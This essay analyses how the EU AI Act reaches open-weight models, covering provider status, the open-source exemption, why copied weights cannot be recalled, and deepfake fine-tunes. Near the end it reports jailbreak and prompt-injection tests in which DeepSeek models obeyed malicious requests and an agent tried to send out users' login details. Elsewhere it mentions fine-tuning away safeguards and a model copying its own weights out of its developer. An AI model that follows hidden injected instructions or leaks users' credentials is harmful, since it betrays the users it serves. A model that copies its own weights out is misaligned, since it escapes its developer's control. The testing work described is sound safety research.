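A British court could order internet providers to block 4chan because the forum runs on its owner's servers. Blocking does little against an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it on their own machine. If the chatbot company in country A published its model's weights and then shut down, hospitals in country B could keep using the model without contacting the company, and it would still give wrong doses.

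This independence attracts many businesses. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, recounts that US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026. European firms have been moving to Chinese models they can run themselves, partly to avoid such a shutdown and partly to save money. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it switched to DeepSeek-V3. The independence that protects these firms from a US shutdown also prevents the EU from recalling the models.

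### Who counts as the provider

One person may develop an open-weight model and another may bring it to Europe, so it can be hard to tell who meets the AI Act's definition of a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the definition. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind providers or courts.

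| Situation | Provider of the model | Whom EU authorities might reach |
|---|---|---|
| A known foreign developer publishes the weights | The developer | The developer, if it answers; hosts and business users in the EU |
| The developer excludes the EU, and another company brings the model in | The company that builds the model into a system for the EU | That company, if it has a presence in the EU |
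| Someone fine-tunes the model and uploads the result | The modifier, but normally only if the change took more than a third of the original training compute | Usually the host |
| The uploader is anonymous or defunct, or leaked the model | An unknown or vanished provider, or nobody | Hosts and business users in the EU |

#### A known developer publishes the weights

A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider, so DeepSeek, not Hugging Face, is the provider of the models DeepSeek publishes on Hugging Face. The first upload for direct download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market. If several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the project.

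Under the Act, a developer is a provider only if it supplies the model commercially. A company that gives away a model to attract customers would normally meet this requirement, but a student who shares one as a hobby may not, in which case the model has a known developer but no provider.

#### The developer excludes the EU

Some developers use their licences to try to stay outside the Act. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. Under the guidelines, a developer can avoid becoming the provider if it rules out distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' systems. A company that nevertheless builds the model into a system and offers that system in the EU becomes the model's provider.

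Suppose a firm in Singapore builds a tutoring app on a Hunyuan model and sells it in Germany. The firm would be breaking Tencent's licence, and it would have to document how Tencent trained the model, which it probably does not know. The Commission would still be dealing with a provider abroad, but one that knows less about the model than Tencent does. If the firm were in Munich, the Commission would at least have a provider it could fine.

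Meta's licence for the Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, denies rights to people and companies based in the EU, but Europeans may use products that others have built on the models. That does not look like a complete exclusion, so Meta probably remains the provider when an American company sells such a product in Europe.

The guidelines do not settle whether the Act applies when a model's licence excludes Europeans but they can still download it. The wording favours the developer, since the licence clearly excludes them. On that reading, a developer could avoid complying with the Act simply by adding a sentence to its licence, although it would lose European businesses that respect licences.

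#### Someone fine-tunes the model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples, to change how it behaves. The Commission treats whoever fine-tunes a model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

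DeepSeek-V3 shows how high that threshold is. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A modifier would have to use more than 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to become a provider, over ten times the 10²³ threshold at which the Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose.

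If the modifier cannot estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold. A modifier who meets it need only document the changes, but must appoint a representative if based outside the EU. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on all the safety duties for such models.

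The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Teaching a model a new language can take far more computing power than undoing the training that makes it refuse to help with a poison. Ansari found that fine-tuning defeats safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it, such as a filter run by a hosting company, can survive. Because the one-third rule is only indicative, the Commission could still treat someone as a provider for stripping the safeguards from a very capable model.

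The guidelines also suggest that the original developer has some responsibility for smaller modifications. The reason given for the threshold is that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones, so the developer of a model with systemic risk ought to assume before release that somebody will remove the model's safeguards.

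#### The uploader is unknown, gone or a thief

An anonymous uploader may well be a provider in law, but the Commission would face the same problem the Dutch authority had with Locatefamily.com. It could ask the hosting site for account details, but these may be only an email address. If the provider was a company that has dissolved, nobody is left to fine or to produce the documentation.

A leak is different because the developer did not choose to supply the model. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. If a model that its developer had never released in the EU leaked this way today, the developer would not have placed it on the EU market and the leaker would not have developed it, so under a literal reading of the Act the model would have no provider.

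The Act does more to prevent leaks than to deal with their consequences. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect the weights, and the Commission considers the theft of weights a serious incident that they must report. This includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. But these duties apply only to companies that are already providers, so a laboratory that has released nothing in Europe could lose control of its best model's weights without having to tell the Commission.

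### The open-source exemption

Even a known developer may have few obligations to the Commission. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from drawing up technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on their models. Article 54(6), reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts them from appointing a representative.

The provider's two remaining duties are to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of its training data. These remain because a model's weights do not reveal what its developer trained it on.

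To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A ban on commercial use disqualifies the model, as does a requirement that large companies obtain a separate licence. Meta's Llama models do not qualify, although Meta calls them open source, because their licences impose this requirement on companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The licence may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, and the provider may charge for optional services, such as technical support, if the model itself remains free.

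Lawmakers reasoned that openly published models are already transparent and help research. That is a fair reason to require less paperwork, since businesses can examine the models themselves, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement for a representative, because someone still has to answer questions about training data and past incidents. The exemption leaves the Commission without a guaranteed local contact for the models that are hardest to withdraw.

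The exemption ends if a model presents systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate models below that level. The provider then needs a representative and full documentation, and must meet the safety duties in Article 55.

#### What DeepSeek owes

The Act contains no 70-billion-parameter test for systemic risk, although Huxiu equates the threshold with about that number. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but took only about a third of 10²⁵ operations to train, because it activates a small part of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek released the model before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

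V4, DeepSeek's newer open-weight model, has no such extra time. It is larger than V3 and may approach or cross the threshold, but the Commission does not seem to have announced a decision. If V4 is below the threshold and its licence qualifies, DeepSeek would need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary. If V4 is above the threshold, DeepSeek would also have to appoint a representative under the AI Act and notify the Commission. When DeepSeek appointed Prighter as its representative in 2025, it did so under the GDPR.

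Little is public about whether DeepSeek complies. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose models included no Chinese developers. A year later, Chinese model makers were also absent from a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Both codes are voluntary, so staying out is not a breach. The Commission expects companies outside the first code to explain how they comply by other means, and it may send them more requests for information.

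The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe the confidential system used to file those explanations, so DeepSeek may have filed one without outsiders knowing. It is also not known whether DeepSeek received the Commission's copyright questions in August 2026.

### Why copied weights cannot come back

If the Commission asked DeepSeek to withdraw a model under Article 93, DeepSeek could delete it from its Hugging Face page and stop offering it through its own service. This would make the model harder for new users to obtain, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it, since downloaded copies do not depend on DeepSeek's servers.

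Other people could also upload the model again. DeepSeek has released models under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone redistribute them, so it could hardly use copyright to remove copies made under it. The AI Act's exemption depends on this kind of licence, so a provider that qualifies has given up one of the few legal means it might have used to carry out a withdrawal.

Meta had kept that option with LLaMA and sent copyright notices to sites hosting the leaked files. But people had already shared the files through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another, so removing the copies on well-known websites could not stop the distribution.

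A recall is harder still because DeepSeek has no list of the people who downloaded its weights and no way to deactivate their copies. It would have to ask all of them to delete the files, and many would have no reason to agree.

A regulator that approved or withdrew the official version of a model would still have to deal with modified versions one by one. According to Christakis, a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returns over 1,000 derivative models. The security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official R1 weights, but did find variants that could run hidden code on a user's computer when loaded.

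#### Deepfakes on Demand

The best evidence on how such variants spread concerns image generators. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford analysed the public descriptions and download counts of models on Hugging Face and Civitai. They looked for variants fine-tuned to produce pictures of a particular, identifiable person.

The researchers found almost 35,000 model variants made to depict specific people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of them, and many had descriptions indicating that they were for making sexual images. The people depicted ranged from international celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

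A common way to make these variants is to train a small add-on file and leave the original model unchanged. This can take as few as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Such a card might perform around 10¹⁷ operations in that time, several hundred thousand times fewer than a third of 10²³. Under the one-third rule, someone who makes a model this way to generate fake nude images of a classmate would therefore not become a provider of a general-purpose model.

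The study is limited because a variant's description does not prove what people did with it, and one person may download the same file several times. The figures also predate Civitai's ban on models of real people. But they show that a regulator pursuing individual modifiers would have tens of thousands of cases from two websites alone.

### Hosts, payment firms and Civitai

Hosting sites are easier to find than the people who upload to them. Hugging Face is an American company with a French subsidiary, so European authorities can reach it within the EU. But the AI Act gives it few duties for the models it hosts, because the uploader is the provider and the Act's rules for distributors cover AI systems, not models. A regulator could send it a notice under the Digital Services Act, as Berlin's data protection authority did to the app stores, but Hugging Face would then have to judge whether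 a model's weights are illegal, which is harder than judging a photograph.

Payment firms have affected Civitai more than regulators have. Users pay the site to generate images or to support it. In April 2025 it tightened its rules on sexual and violent content to satisfy payment companies. In May its card processor stopped serving it anyway because it still allowed explicit AI-generated images, and users had to pay by other means, such as cryptocurrency.

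That month Civitai also banned models and images depicting real people, including non-sexual ones. It cited payment companies' demands and new laws, including the EU AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. The laws may have contributed, but losing card payments was the more immediate threat to its business.

The ban removed the largest known collection of these models from public view, but people who had already downloaded them kept their copies. In July 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number in the Oxford study, so the ban probably made many of them harder to find.

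Payment pressure has the same drawback as leaving a removal to an app store, since people who lose lawful content have no official order to challenge in court. It also does not work on a host that offers everything for free and is funded by donations.

Civitai's withdrawal from Britain in July 2025 reduced its legal risk there and stopped British visitors from casually browsing its models. But the block applies only to downloads, so a British user who had already saved a model could still make images of a neighbour on a home computer, long after the withdrawal. Someone without a saved model could use a VPN or another site. Leaving a country therefore ends only the supply from that library, whereas for a service such as 4chan it ends most of the activity that worried the regulator.

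### Cloud companies and businesses that use the model

The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware, which many customers rent. Microsoft and Amazon added DeepSeek-R1 to their cloud services within days of it becoming widely known in January 2025. Both companies have offices and customers in Europe. They can filter the model's answers or stop running it for everyone who uses it through them, which a site that only offers downloads cannot do. But hosting a model that DeepSeek has already placed on the market does not by itself make them its provider under the AI Act, so a regulator may have to rely on their cooperation or on other laws.

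Ansari notes that these controls become ineffective when people run models on their own hardware. As useful models get smaller, fewer users need a cloud company to run them.

Companies that build a model into a product give the regulator a more lasting point of contact. Huxiu reports that Siemens has agreed with Alibaba Cloud to integrate Alibaba's Qwen models into software for managing industrial products. If a fault in Qwen made that software dangerous, German authorities could go to Siemens, whose engineers could replace the model or limit what it does.

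Article 25 places clear duties on such companies when the product is high-risk. A firm that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for a high-risk purpose, such as sorting job applicants, becomes the provider of the high-risk system. From December 2027 it must meet the Act's requirements, and it cannot excuse a failure to do so by blaming the developer in Hangzhou that trained the model.

The provider of a high-risk AI system may need help from the developer of the model it uses. The amended Article 25(4), published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider and the model's supplier to set out in a written agreement the information, technical access and assistance that the provider needs. Makers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

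Requiring a contract between a model's developer and every business that builds a high-risk product on it fits open weights badly, because a firm can download a model without the developer knowing the firm exists. The developer would have to negotiate with all of these businesses or leave them unable to comply. Large suppliers such as Alibaba can offer a standard contract to paying customers. A small developer that has moved on to other work probably will not, and careful firms may avoid its model as a result. That would put useful pressure on developers, because a model would have more commercial value if its developer were willing to answer questions.

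Authorities can also order a deployer, such as a hospital, to stop using a faulty chatbot, wherever the model came from. They first have to know that the hospital uses it, and if the model runs on the hospital's own computers, that use won't show up on a foreign website or in an app store. Requiring deployers to keep a list of the models they run would help more than placing another duty on the developer.

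### The ban on systems for intimate images

The AI Act now bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban applies to using these systems as well as supplying them, and open-source systems are not exempt. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher. The ban is days old, and no case under it seems to have become public.

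A supplier breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such images. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain "without requiring significant technical modification". If adding a 15-minute fine-tune does not count as significant, the developer of almost any open image model could be responsible for what others make with it. Otherwise, the responsibility falls on whoever made the add-on, who is often anonymous.

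The second reading seems closer to the text, since the add-on changes how the model behaves. But the add-on is arguably not a complete AI system, because it does nothing without a model and software to run it. Authorities would have a stronger case against a website that lets visitors generate the images directly than against one that only offers the file.

Lawmakers recognised that a developer loses control of a model when it publishes it. According to the recitals to the EU's amending law, suppliers must correct misuse as far as is reasonable, taking into account how they released the system, "such as open-source releases". A company with a web service can close abusive users' accounts, but a developer that has given away its weights can do little except publish a safer version, so its precautions before release matter most. These could include removing sexual images from the training data,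 which makes the model worse at producing them even after someone deletes a filter.

The ban on use applies only to deployers, which excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. If a man at home uses AI to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image, criminal law applies instead. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce such images and then publish them, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Where a country goes no further than the directive, someone who makes the images but keeps them private may commit no crime, unless the images show a child.

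For these users, ordinary police work matters more than control of the model. Police can seize a computer in Lyon, whereas the AI Office has no power to seize a server in Hangzhou. But the police can normally act only after a victim has discovered the harm and complained.

### Testing without permission, and repair without a developer

For regulators, open-weight models have one large advantage over closed chatbots, which is that regulators can use the weights to test a model without asking its provider for anything. The provider cannot watch the tests or show examiners a safer version than the one it released.

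*ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is already running Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked their developers for special access. The centre is comparing the models' abilities, weaknesses and risks with those of American and European models. ENISA is also testing a couple of Chinese models. A Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the centre's work, so its results may not provide the evidence for an enforcement case.

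According to Christakis, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's models on its own hardware in 2025 and tried 17 well-known methods of tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. The models then complied with 94% to 100% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. In another test, the centre hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. DeepSeek's most robust model tried to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, while the American models averaged 4%.

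The centre belongs to a government that regards DeepSeek as a rival, but anyone who doubts its results for DeepSeek can download the same weights and repeat the tests. Outsiders can rarely do this with a closed model. A regulator still needs the company's records to learn what the company knew before release, as it would with a closed chatbot.

Finding a fault also does not repair it, but anyone with the skill can fix their own copy, and sometimes a company does so for others. In February 2025 the American AI company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese original avoided. A hospital's software supplier could retrain the medical chatbot to give correct doses, or place a check between the model and the patient. The supplier would not need the developer's permission, and a change this small would not normally make it the model's provider.

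A fix for an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it. When a company fixes a chatbot on its own servers, every user has the new version the same day. With downloaded weights, each user has to hear about the fault, trust the person offering the fix and replace the old file. A regulator can publish a warning and order the hospitals it knows about to update, but it cannot find a clinic that downloaded the model two years ago and never checked for updates.
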